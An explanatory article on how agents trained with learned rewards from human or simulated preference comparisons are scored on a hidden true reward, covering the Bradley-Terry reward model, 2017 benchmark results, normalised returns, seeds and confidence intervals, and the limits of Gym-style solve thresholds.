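# Scoring learned-reward agents on a hidden true reward: solve thresholds, preference counts and their limits

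## Training on a learned reward and scoring on a hidden one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that its later actions earn more reward. Traditionally, a programmer writes the rule that calculates the reward. This is easy for a video game that keeps a score, but nobody has a good rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Most people could still watch two attempts at either task and pick the better one.

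In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare pieces of behaviour, researchers fit a model to the comparisons, and the agent trains on the model's output instead of a programmed reward. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011, and treat it as part of the wider field of reinforcement learning from human feedback, whose best-known application is ChatGPT.

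To test whether such a method produces an agent that does its task, researchers usually choose a task that already has a programmed reward. They withhold this *hidden reward* from the agent, train the agent on the *learned reward* derived from the comparisons, and use the hidden reward only for scoring. Many papers call the hidden reward the "true" or "ground-truth" reward.

### The basic terms, with a cart and a pole

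CartPole is a small simulated task in Gymnasium, a software library of practice problems for reinforcement learning. An upright pole is attached by a free hinge to a cart that moves along a frictionless track. The aim is to keep the pole from falling over. The cart, pole, track and simulated physics make up the *environment*.

According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the environment gives the agent four numbers at every step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent responds by pushing the cart left or right. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes that network's parameters.

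An *episode* is one run from start to finish. A CartPole episode begins with the pole at a small random offset from upright and ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* calls a fall a "termination" and running out of time a "truncation", so a truncated CartPole episode is a success.

The reward is +1 for every step, including the last. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so a policy that drops the pole after 40 steps gets a return of 40, and the maximum is 500. The return can vary with the starting position, so researchers average it over several episodes.

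OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, defines a second kind of return, the discounted return, in which a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup> for some γ below 1. With γ at 0.99, a perfect 500-step CartPole episode has a discounted return of about 99. Many algorithms discount rewards during training, but the scores in papers are mostly undiscounted sums.

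The *intended task* is what the designers want done, independent of the software. In CartPole, the intended task (keep the pole up) and the programmed reward (a point for each step before it falls) are very close. They can differ much more in other environments.

### How comparisons become a reward

The standard reference for the modern method is Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the product of a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. Their system has two neural networks. One is the policy. The other is the reward model, which takes an observation and an action and outputs a single number, the learned reward. Training is a loop:

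1. The agent acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of the learned rewards. The environment's own reward plays no part.
2. The system picks pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the recorded behaviour and shows each pair to a person. The person answers that one clip is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to tell.
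3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model until its outputs fit the answers collected so far.

Each answer is a *preference label*. The labels can also come from a *simulated teacher*, a program that looks up which clip earned more hidden reward.

All three processes run at the same time. In the robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their comparisons from an untrained policy, whose clips show mostly random movement, and collected the rest during training. The reward model therefore keeps receiving labels on the agent's latest behaviour. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, consider this a safety feature because a person can spot undesired behaviour and correct it while the agent is still learning.

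The choice of which pairs to show is less settled. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this method crude, and it made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found it no better than picking pairs at random and went back to doing that.

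The labellers needed very little expertise. For one of the 2017 tasks, a version of the cart and pole, contractors were told that the pendulum "should be pointing approximately up". They were also told to expect many ties, because the pendulum would often have fallen in both clips. The general instruction was to choose the clip in which better things happen, and to judge only what the clip showed.

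To get from these answers to a reward, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write $\hat R(A)$ for the learned reward summed over all the steps of clip A. The model gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}$$

Suppose the learned reward sums to 2 over clip A and to 1 over clip B. Then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, so the reward model predicts that a person would choose A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

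Training then compares the predictions with the labels, by means of the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

The sum runs over all labelled pairs. If the person chose A, then $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0. A tie makes both one half, and the system discards pairs the person could not compare. In the example above, a vote for A adds 0.31 to the loss (the negative natural logarithm of 0.73), and a vote for B adds 1.31. Training lowers the loss, so a vote for B raises the learned reward of clip B and lowers that of clip A, and this change is larger than the opposite change a vote for A would cause. A tie moves the two clips' summed rewards closer together.

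Christiano and colleagues corrected the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. Without this correction, the predicted probability approaches 1 as the gap in reward between two clips grows, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The correction lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps every prediction at or below 0.95.

For clips of equal length, only the difference between the two sums matters, so sums of 12 and 11 would also have given 0.73. The comparisons therefore leave the zero point of the learned reward undetermined, and both Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues rescale the model's outputs to a convenient average and spread. As a result, a total of 300 points under one reward model cannot be compared with 300 under another, or with 300 in CartPole. A rising total does show that the agent is getting better at raising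 the model's output, but finding out whether it is also getting better at the task requires a measure from outside the training loop.

Many details of the method have changed since 2017, but this core has not. *UBP2* (2026), which studies how to choose queries efficiently, uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and gives its agent a limited number of queries and no access to the ground-truth reward. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) also uses this formula, takes its labels from a scripted teacher based on the hidden reward, and reports the average return per episode.

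### Why hide a reward that already exists

CartPole already has a good reward, so training on it directly seems, at first, more sensible than learning a substitute from comparisons.

CartPole already has a programmed reward, so it doesn't need preference learning. The method is for tasks without one, and the missing reward also means that the agent can't be scored automatically. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) write in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, that they would rather evaluate with real people but have no access to the reward function in a person's head, so they use existing tasks instead. Ibarz and colleagues say they use Atari games because the game's reward allows an objective evaluation and can generate simulated labels quickly.

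Christiano and colleagues distinguished *quantitative* evaluation, where the researchers know a reward function *r*, from evaluation where they don't, and most later work follows this distinction. They say that *r* "generates" a person's preferences if the person always prefers the clip with the larger sum of *r*. When that holds, an agent that has learned from the person's choices ought to earn a high return under *r*, ideally almost as high as an agent trained on *r* directly. Their agents came close to that level on most of the simulated robots and several of the games.

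A simulated teacher that makes no errors satisfies the "if" in this definition by construction. With human labellers, the condition is an assumption, because a labeller may misread a clip or want something that *r* does not reward. A low return can then mean either that the method failed or that it faithfully learned a different goal.

When no reward function exists, evaluation has to be *qualitative*. The researchers start from a goal in plain language, have a person judge the agent's behaviour against it, and publish videos. In their best-known example, Hopper, a simulated single leg that normally has to hop forward, learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had a reward function. After 900 queries, which took less than an hour of human time, it could do a backflip, land upright and repeat the move. By then the policy had gone through about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to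 OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

The backflip result is also hard to compare with other methods, because team members gave the feedback themselves and OpenAI published a description and a video, with no score for a rival method to beat. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, a formula that multiplies backward roll by a factor that depends on height and a few other quantities. The agent they trained on it also flipped, but they judged its flip much less elegant than that of the agent trained on human feedback. Anyone could now use the formula as a hidden reward to score other agents. The scores would be exact and repeatable, but they would not measure the elegance that made the researchers prefer the agent trained on feedback.

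Another of the 2017 demonstrations went further by using a goal that conflicted with the game's own reward. In Enduro, a racing game, the player scores by overtaking other cars. Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 queries to train an agent to stay level with them instead. It did so for a substantial part of each episode, though it had trouble when the background changed. This agent would score lower under the game's reward for doing what the labelers asked. A hidden reward is a fair measure only when the labelers want roughly the behavior it rewards.

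Results on borrowed tasks may also fail to carry over to real ones because a reward that somebody could program may be easy to learn. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards for their simulated robots are all second-degree polynomials of the inputs, so a much simpler reward model would have been enough for those tasks alone. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a later check of existing benchmarks for learning from fixed datasets, which found many of them unsuitable for testing preference methods because the reward they require is too simple. Success on such tasks is evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it would cope with a task like cleaning a messy table.

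### The three numbers in a results section

Studies of this kind report up to three figures. One is the *hidden return*, the agent's average return under the hidden reward, which is meant to show how well the agent performs the task. Researchers usually compare it with the return of an agent trained directly on the hidden reward.

Some studies also report whether the agent crossed a *solve threshold*, the average return at which an environment counts as solved. For the current version of CartPole, Gymnasium registers a threshold of 475 out of a possible 500. A threshold is meant to let readers who don't know how CartPole is scored tell whether the agent is any good.

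The third figure is the number of *preference labels* the method used, which represents the human effort involved. It matters because labels are slow to collect and provide little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person supplies only a few hundred bits per hour by labelling preferences. Lee and colleagues therefore define the goal as producing the behaviour a human teacher wants with as few queries as possible.

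The figures are most useful together. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares several formulas for how people choose between clips. It plots performance against the number of human preferences, once with near-optimal performance as the threshold and once with the much laxer threshold of beating an agent that acts at random.

In a hypothetical CartPole result, an agent has an average hidden return of 480 after 300 labels. This means it kept the pole up for an average of 480 out of 500 steps, which passes the threshold of 475. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, the labelling would have taken a person 15 to 25 minutes.

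Scoring on the hidden reward measures the agent directly and the reward model only indirectly. The return depends on the reward model, the algorithm that trained the policy and the environment, so a poor result does not show which of them caused it. A good result does not show that the reward model is accurate either, because, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, a policy can perform well without a perfectly accurate one. They recommend also testing the reward model separately, for instance on comparisons it has not seen.

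## The average hidden return as a score

An average hidden return of 480 depends on which version of the policy researchers choose to run, for how many episodes, and how many times they repeat the training from scratch. They also need another agent's score for comparison, because what counts as a good score varies by environment.

### Episodes, seeds and reference agents

Most studies pause training at regular intervals, run the current policy for a fixed number of episodes and average the hidden returns. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026), which tests a method that learns robot control from recorded behaviour, used 25 episodes at each check. Christiano and colleagues instead plotted the hidden reward that agents earned during training, averaged over five consecutive batches of experience for the robots and about 150,000 consecutive frames for the games.

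Two training runs of identical code can produce very different policies, because the neural network starts with random parameters and the agent explores partly at random. Averaging over episodes doesn't reduce this variation, so researchers train several agents with different *seeds*, the numbers that initialise the random number generator, and average their scores.

An example from ordinary reinforcement learning shows how much this can matter. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it loses a point per step for up to 200 steps. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve new learning algorithms, reports that one of them averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten. Two of the three runs failed, compared with two of the ten. Neither average matches any run's score, since each run scored either about −130 or exactly −200,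 and running each policy for more episodes would not have helped.

Researchers also have to choose when to take the score. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, regard averaging the last training episodes as fairly safe. Some studies instead report the best score an agent reached at any point, which tends to be too high because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. When Agarwal and colleagues rescored an older algorithm, DER, with the peak-based procedure used for a newer one, CURL, DER scored far above CURL's published result, although the published comparison had put CURL ahead.

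Taranovic and colleagues also report a peak, but they first average the checks over a sliding window of eight, which removes some of the noise. Peaks have a further problem when the reward is learned, because finding the best moment requires looking at the hidden reward, which a real task would not have.

Studies compare an agent's score with those of up to three kinds of reference agent. An agent trained on the hidden reward indicates what the learning algorithm can do with full information. A random agent shows what an untrained policy earns. An imitation agent copies the actions in recorded data, and it matters most for methods that learn from such data. Taranovic and colleagues tested CPL, an earlier preference method, with 50 labels on each of ten robot-arm tasks. CPL completed the task in 42.9% of episodes on average, which was worse than the 46.2% achieved by plain imitation.

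### The 2017 benchmark results

Christiano and colleagues chose eight robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In two, the agent balances a single or double pendulum on a cart. In another, it moves an arm to a target, and in the other five it makes a simulated body (a hopper, walker, swimmer, cheetah or ant) travel to the right. For each task, they trained one agent on 700 human labels. They trained others on 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from an *oracle*, a simulated teacher that makes no errors, and others directly on the hidden reward.

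On all eight tasks, learned-reward agents given 700 labels nearly matched the average performance of agents trained on the hidden reward. However, their training was less stable and their results varied more from run to run.

The seven Atari games were harder. The human labellers answered 5,500 queries per game. The paper lists the oracle's label counts as 350, 700 and 1,400 again, probably an error copied from the robot tasks, because the discussion of the results refers to 3,300 labels. With 3,300 oracle labels, the agents matched or came close to the hidden-reward agents on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they eventually got near that level, but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it, but they still improved a good deal. They often cleared the first level of Space Invaders, and scored 20 points on Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

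Human labels usually gave similar or slightly worse results than the same number of oracle labels. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing to judge.

The human results deserve less weight than the others. Each curve for human labels comes from a single training run, whereas the other curves average five runs for the robots and three for the games. One contractor departed from the labelling schedule for Hopper, which made that curve irregular, and one of the researchers labelled the clips for Reacher (the arm) and Cheetah. A gap between the human and oracle curves could reflect the labels or chance differences between runs, like those in MountainCar. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels take about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, so two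 extra runs for each game would have added only roughly $500 in labour.

### When an agent beats the reference

In a few cases, Christiano and colleagues' agents outscored agents trained on the hidden reward itself. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 1,400 oracle labels scored slightly higher.

This seems paradoxical, since the oracle's labels contain only information from the hidden reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be better *shaped*, meaning that it rewards the agent more for steps towards a goal. Their reward model tended to assign positive reward to any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. An agent can learn faster from this signal, even though its score still comes from the hidden reward.

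Human labellers can supply reward shaping. Contractors comparing clips of the four-legged Ant had instructions to prefer those in which the robot stood upright, and to break ties by speed. The resulting agent clearly outperformed those trained on oracle labels. The hidden reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but this hand-written bonus was less useful. Better shaping from the labellers is a plausible explanation for the result, but not an established one, because the human result comes from a single run.

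In the racing game Enduro, the reference agent, which was trained on the hidden reward, had trouble starting to learn because an agent that steers at random seldom overtakes anyone and so receives almost no reward. The labellers favoured clips that showed any progress towards passing another car, and the agent trained on their answers beat the reference agent. It did about as well as DQN, a different algorithm that had learned from the game's own reward. The reference agent's low score was therefore partly due to a weakness in its algorithm, A3C.

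The highest possible average hidden return is that of the best possible policy, which is 500 in CartPole. In most environments nobody knows the best policy, and the reference agent is only what one algorithm found in limited training. If its return is well below the maximum, another agent can score higher.

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated walker on recorded data. With the same algorithm, two different learned rewards each produced a better agent than the true reward did. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) reports that a preference-trained method beat a baseline with full access to rewards on a robot reaching task, and calls the result surprising.

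Evidence suggests that an agent taught by error-free preferences can be outperformed by other preference-based agents. Lee and colleagues compared several simulated teachers on a four-legged walking task, and two of them produced better agents than the error-free teacher did. One declared a tie when two clips had similar returns, and the other skipped queries in which neither clip was good. Strictly speaking, both gave the agent less information about the hidden reward. Some papers still treat error-free preferences as a ceiling. *PRIMT* (2025), for example, describes an agent taught this way as an "upper-bound oracle" that shows the best any preference-based method could achieve.

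A score above the reference therefore has at least two possible explanations. The learned reward may be easier to learn from, or the reference agent may be poor. Training the reference agent for longer, or with another algorithm, helps to distinguish between these explanations.

### Normalised return and its arithmetic

Raw returns from different tasks have no common scale. Returns for the same robot can also differ between papers. Christiano and colleagues, for example, stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over and charged a penalty instead, so their raw scores do not match scores from the standard versions. Lee and colleagues deal with the problem by dividing by the reference agent's score:

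$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the preference-trained agent}}{\text{average return of the agent trained on the hidden reward}}$$

If the preference-trained agent has an average return of 50 and the reference agent has one of 100, the normalised return is 0.5. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change this score.

Adding a constant to every agent's return changes the normalised return. Suppose every agent gets 100 extra points per episode. The agents behave as before and the gap between them is still 50 points, but their averages rise from 50 and 100 to 150 and 200, so the normalised return rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

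Negative returns cause a worse problem. If the preference-trained agent averages −300 and the reference −150, the preference-trained agent lost twice as many points, but the formula gives 2, as if it had done twice as well. Negative returns are common. Li and colleagues report average returns between about −2,237 and −22 for a version of CartPole. They sensibly give the raw figures, because with −22 as the reference, the worst of those agents would have a normalised return of about 100.

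The faults arise because the formula treats a return of zero as "no performance", and zero usually has no such meaning. Subtracting the average return of a random agent gives the scale a meaningful zero. With $A$ for the agent's average return, $H$ for that of the hidden-reward agent and $R$ for that of a random agent, the corrected score is

$$\frac{A - R}{H - R}$$

A random agent now scores 0 and the reference agent scores 1. If a random agent averages 20 in the first example and −400 in the negative one, the two formulas compare as follows:

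| Case | Random agent | Preference-trained agent | Hidden-reward agent | Simple ratio | With random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 20 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 100 added per episode | 120 | 150 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Negative returns | −400 | −300 | −150 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

The extra 100 points cancel in both the numerator and the denominator. The corrected score in the last row means the agent has covered 40% of the distance from random behaviour to the reference.

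The simple ratio caused little distortion in Lee and colleagues' experiments because they applied it to two walking tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where episode scores run from 0 to 1,000 and so can't be negative. It still slightly overstates an agent's performance whenever random behaviour scores above zero.

Even after subtracting a baseline, a weak reference agent makes the denominator small and inflates every score. Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of distortion on Procgen, a set of 16 games for which researchers often divide by the score of a standard algorithm, PPO. A few games produced ratios so large that they dominated the average. Agarwal and colleagues recommend rescaling between each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead, so that the result doesn't depend on any one agent.

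A version of the corrected formula is now standard for D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded robot behaviour. It gives a random agent a score of 0 and an expert a score of 100. Scores above 100 are fairly common. For example, the two learned rewards that beat the true reward in Yuan and colleagues' walker experiment reached 107.2 and 108.4.

### Success rates for robot arms

Lee and colleagues used the *success rate*, the share of episodes in which the arm completes the task, instead of the return for their two robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection. Most later work on Meta-World does the same.

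The programmed rewards in Meta-World exist mainly to guide learning, and they give credit for partial progress such as moving the gripper towards an object. An arm that hovers beside a door handle for a whole episode can get a fairly high return without opening the door. A success rate counts only completed tasks. It also needs no rescaling, since 80% means the same proportion of episodes on every task.

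The simulator determines whether an episode succeeds. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on rewards from a model that watches video, describes a typical procedure. A simulated episode counts as a success if it meets the task's condition at any timestep, even if the arm pushes a ball into a goal and then knocks it out again. The success rate is the share of 20 episodes that succeed, averaged over three seeds.

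Twenty episodes give a fairly rough estimate. For a policy with a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 20}$, or about 9 percentage points, not counting any differences between seeds.

A success rate also relies on a fixed cut-off, so it counts a near miss the same as a complete failure, and a slow success the same as a quick one. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) argues that losing this information makes benchmarks less efficient and causes them to saturate, with good methods bunched near the top. Window Close, one of the tasks Taranovic and colleagues used, is nearly saturated. With 500 labels, four of the methods they compared scored between 96% and 99%, and imitation alone scored 91%.

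### Averages and intervals over a few runs

Training takes a lot of computation, and Agarwal and colleagues found that most studies in deep reinforcement learning rely on 3 to 10 runs per task. To see how misleading such small samples can be, they trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They then drew small groups of runs at random and calculated the result that a paper with only those runs would have reported.

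The results varied widely. The usual summary was the median score across games, and estimating it reliably took 50 to 100 runs. An agent could also score zero on nearly half of the games without affecting the median. The mean does count every game, but one extremely high score can dominate it.

Agarwal and colleagues propose the *interquartile mean* as a compromise. It pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A single extreme run can't shift it much, and because it uses half of the data, it needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a real improvement.

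They also recommend a 95% confidence interval around the result, computed with the stratified bootstrap. A computer draws a new set of runs for each task from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the interquartile mean. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the answers. On the Atari games, the intervals were trustworthy with as few as 10 runs per game but too narrow with 3. When Agarwal and colleagues applied such intervals to published results on the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly improved on.

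The interquartile mean of a single task's runs can hide failures. For the ten MountainCar runs it would be about −130, because it discards both runs that never reached the top. Readers need to know about those two runs to judge how dependable the training is. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also suggest plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, and publishing every individual run. The MountainCar curve would stay at 80% between −200 and about −130, which would make the failures obvious.

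The number after a ± sign can also mean different things. Suppose the scores of ten seeds have a standard deviation of 10 points. One paper may report that as ±10. Another may report the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of seeds, or ±3.2. A third may report two standard errors, or ±6.3.

No interval covers a source of variation that the experiment held fixed. If every seed learns from the same person's labels, the spread doesn't measure how results would vary with another person. Taranovic and colleagues avoided this in a small human study by collecting 50 comparisons per task from each of ten labellers and training each of their ten seeds on a different person's answers. The spread they report therefore includes differences between people, which Christiano and colleagues could not measure with single human runs.

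### What papers report now

Papers now usually score robot arms by success rate. For walking and running robots, some report raw returns and others the D4RL score. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which studies learning from several labellers, some of them unreliable, plots the true episode return of its preference-trained agent beside that of an agent trained on the hidden reward with SAC, a standard algorithm. In one test on a simulated cheetah, one of four simulated labellers systematically gave wrong answers, but the preference-trained agent still kept pace with the SAC agent from about the middle of training.

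The table sets some recent choices beside those of Lee and colleagues, whose benchmark many of these studies build on.

| Study | Main scores | Seeds | Spread shown | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Interquartile mean of normalised return or success rate | 10 | 95% confidence interval | Agent trained on the hidden reward |
| Taranovic and colleagues | Peak success rate; peak raw return for walking robots | 10 | Two standard errors | Imitation and other preference methods |
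| Yuan and colleagues | Success rate; D4RL score | 5 | Standard deviation | Other preference methods |
| *UBP2* | Interquartile mean of success rate, averaged over training | 5–15 | Standard error | Other preference methods |
| *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* | Raw return; success rate | 5 | Standard deviation | Agent trained on the hidden reward |

Scores with the same name can differ in meaning. Taranovic and colleagues report an average success rate of about 78% over ten Meta-World tasks, and *UBP2* reports about 76% over ten. The 78% is based on the best smoothed result each agent reached during training, whereas the 76% is an average over the whole of training, including the early period when the agent could do little, so it mainly rewards fast learning. The two studies also used different tasks and different numbers of labels, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

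Averaging scores from different scales is another hazard. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an overall average of 78.6 for agents taught by a simulated teacher. That figure combines D4RL scores for three walking and hopping datasets with success rates for four robot-arm tasks. A D4RL score of 105.7 and a success rate of 84% are both respectable, but their average has no clear unit.

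A few researchers skip the agent and score the learned reward itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, worked on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, where training a single policy takes a lot of computing. They ranked the same 500 recorded episodes by the learned reward and by the hidden reward, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A ranking test avoids the computation and randomness of training, but it cannot show what an agent would do once it started to maximise the learned reward. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, remark that the literature has not properly defined how to evaluate a reward.

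## Thresholds that declare a task solved

To normalise a return, researchers need the score of a second agent, which somebody has to train. A solve threshold is published with the environment, so researchers can use it without training another agent. They only need to run their policy for 100 episodes and compare its score with the threshold.

### How the thresholds began

The convention comes from Gym, the library that OpenAI released in 2016 and Gymnasium later replaced. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) wanted users to compare algorithms on both final performance (the average reward per episode once learning is complete) and sample complexity (the amount of experience an algorithm needs to learn). They distrusted final performance on its own because a team can raise it by spending more on computation, and the comparison then reflects budgets more than algorithms.

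They proposed a simple way to measure learning time, which is to count the episodes before the average return exceeds a threshold. They wrote that people choose the threshold for each environment "in an ad-hoc way", for example 90% of the best performance a very heavily trained agent can achieve. They gave no derivation of the threshold for any particular environment. The threshold originally marked only when to stop counting episodes, but the word "solved" suggests much more than that.

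The familiar 100-episode rule appears on OpenAI's *Leaderboard*, a publicly editable wiki page where Gym users recorded their results. For each environment with a threshold, the page defines solving as reaching the threshold average reward over 100 consecutive trials (episodes).

The rule is looser in the current software. In *Register and Make*, a page of the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium documentation, `reward_threshold` is an optional setting that is empty unless an environment's designer sets it. The page describes it once as the threshold "considered for an agent to have learnt the environment" and once as the threshold "for completing the environment". Neither description mentions 100 episodes or how many training runs have to succeed.

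### The main values

The table gives the thresholds from the leaderboard, plus Gymnasium's value for the current version of CartPole.

| Environment | What the agent does | Solve threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v0 | Balances a pole for up to 200 steps | 195 |
| CartPole-v1 | Balances a pole for up to 500 steps | 475 |
| MountainCar-v0 | Rocks an underpowered car up a hill | −110 |
| LunarLander-v2 | Lands a spacecraft on a pad | 200 |
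| BipedalWalker-v2 | Walks on two legs over slightly uneven ground | 300 |
| CarRacing-v0 | Drives a car round a track | 900 |
| Ant-v1 | Makes a four-legged robot run | 6,000 |

Some thresholds are easy to interpret. In MountainCar, the agent loses a point per step, so −110 means that the car reaches the top in about 110 steps on average. The eight successful MountainCar runs described earlier averaged about −130, so those agents climbed the hill but too slowly to count as solving the task. The LunarLander and CarRacing scores combine several quantities, so only someone who knows the reward function can tell what behavior their thresholds of 200 and 900 represent.

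A solve threshold also depends on the environment's version, which is the number after the "v" in its name. Brockman and colleagues promised to raise this number whenever an environment changed, because scores from before and after a change are not comparable. A policy that always drops the pole at step 210 gets a perfect 200 on CartPole-v0, where the episode ends before the fall, but it gets 210 on CartPole-v1, far below that version's threshold.

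Pendulum, Walker2d, Humanoid and FlappyBird have no threshold on the leaderboard. The page labels each an "unsolved environment", which is confusing because it means only that nobody specified a number. For Pendulum and FlappyBird, users compare their best 100-episode averages. According to the Humanoid entry, solving the task means "acquiring human like motions", which an average return cannot confirm. Some of the simulated robots got thresholds only in version 1, after the initial release, according to the version history for Hopper in Gym's documentation.

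Definitions sometimes disagree even for a single environment. The leaderboard gives no threshold for Acrobot, in which a two-link arm swings its free end up to a target height, but the Farama Foundation gives −100. An earlier edition of Gymnasium's CartPole page listed the thresholds as 500 and 200, the highest possible scores, instead of the registered 475 and 195. Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* requires 300 points in 1,600 time steps to solve the normal version and does not mention an average. A claim that an agent "solved" one of these tasks is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the version, the cut-off and the number of episodes.

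### Thresholds above or near the highest possible score

For some time, two of Gym's thresholds were higher than the true average return any agent could achieve. In FrozenLake, an agent tries to cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling through a hole. The ice is slippery, so the agent often moves in a direction it did not choose. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so its average return is the share of episodes in which it succeeds. Gym set the threshold at 0.78 for the 16-square grid and 0.99 for the 64-square grid.

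In *FrozenLake*, a proposed correction to the Gym code, the user ZhiqingXiao (2021) showed that no policy could reach either threshold on average. The environment is small enough to calculate the highest possible average return exactly. On the smaller grid, the calculation starts at the last of the 100 allowed steps and finds the action with the highest expected reward for every square. It uses those expected rewards to find the best actions at the step before, and so on back to the start. The resulting value of the starting square is the highest average return any policy can achieve, which is about 0.74 on the smaller grid and, with 200 steps allowed, about 0.91 on the larger one. OpenAI accepted the correction and lowered the thresholds.

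An agent could still have "solved" the smaller grid by luck. The best possible policy there succeeds in 74% of episodes, so it has roughly a one in five chance of reaching the required 78 successes in 100 episodes. On the larger grid, the best policy succeeds in 91% of episodes and has about a one in a thousand chance of reaching the required 99. Before the correction, a researcher whose agent kept missing the threshold could easily have blamed the learning method, even though no method could have done better.

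Few environments allow this check, because it requires the probability of every outcome of every action and a number of states small enough to enumerate. CartPole's maximum is simpler to find because the time limit fixes it at 500. An agent that could balance the pole for an hour and one that would drop it at step 501 both score 500, so once several methods reach the limit, their scores can't be used to rank their final performance.

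The CartPole-v1 threshold is an average of 475 steps, below the 500-step limit, so agents that behave very differently can pass. An agent that drops the pole at step 480 in every episode averages 480 and solves the task without ever completing an episode. Another agent that lasts all 500 steps in 95% of episodes and drops the pole at step 10 in the rest averages 475.5 and also solves it.

Gymnasium offers an alternative reward for CartPole that reverses the result for both agents. Each step earns 0, except the step on which the pole falls, which earns −1. The threshold is 0, the maximum possible score, so a single fall in 100 episodes is enough to fail. The agent that always drops the pole now averages −1 and the agent that occasionally drops it averages −0.05, so neither passes.

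A registered threshold no longer applies once researchers modify the reward. For example, Li and colleagues' version of CartPole has negative returns, so the registered threshold of 475 does not apply to it.

### Two illustrations with invented scores

An average score can hide failures in LunarLander. According to Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the lander gains points for getting closer to the pad, slowing down and touching the ground with its legs, and loses points for tilting and firing its engines. The final step is worth −100 if the lander crashes or leaves the screen and +100 if it comes to rest.

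**Illustration 1: a lander that often crashes.** Suppose an agent lands well in 85% of episodes, scoring 260 each time, and crashes in the other 15%, scoring −100. Its average return is

$$0.85 \times 260 + 0.15 \times (-100) = 221 - 15 = 206$$

The agent's average score is above 200, so it has solved LunarLander even though it crashes about once in every seven flights. In a given set of 100 episodes, it passes if it crashes no more than 16 times. A more cautious agent that lands safely every time but burns more fuel and scores 190 does not pass.

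The agent passes because the rule averages the scores before applying the cut-off, so high scores from good landings offset low scores from crashes. The Farama Foundation's page instead applies the cut-off to each episode, counting it as a solution if it scores at least 200. By that definition the agent succeeds in 85% of episodes, which at least shows that it sometimes fails. The cautious agent succeeds in 0%, because each of its safe landings falls 10 points short. If the concern is crashes, the simplest remedy is to report how often the agent crashes.

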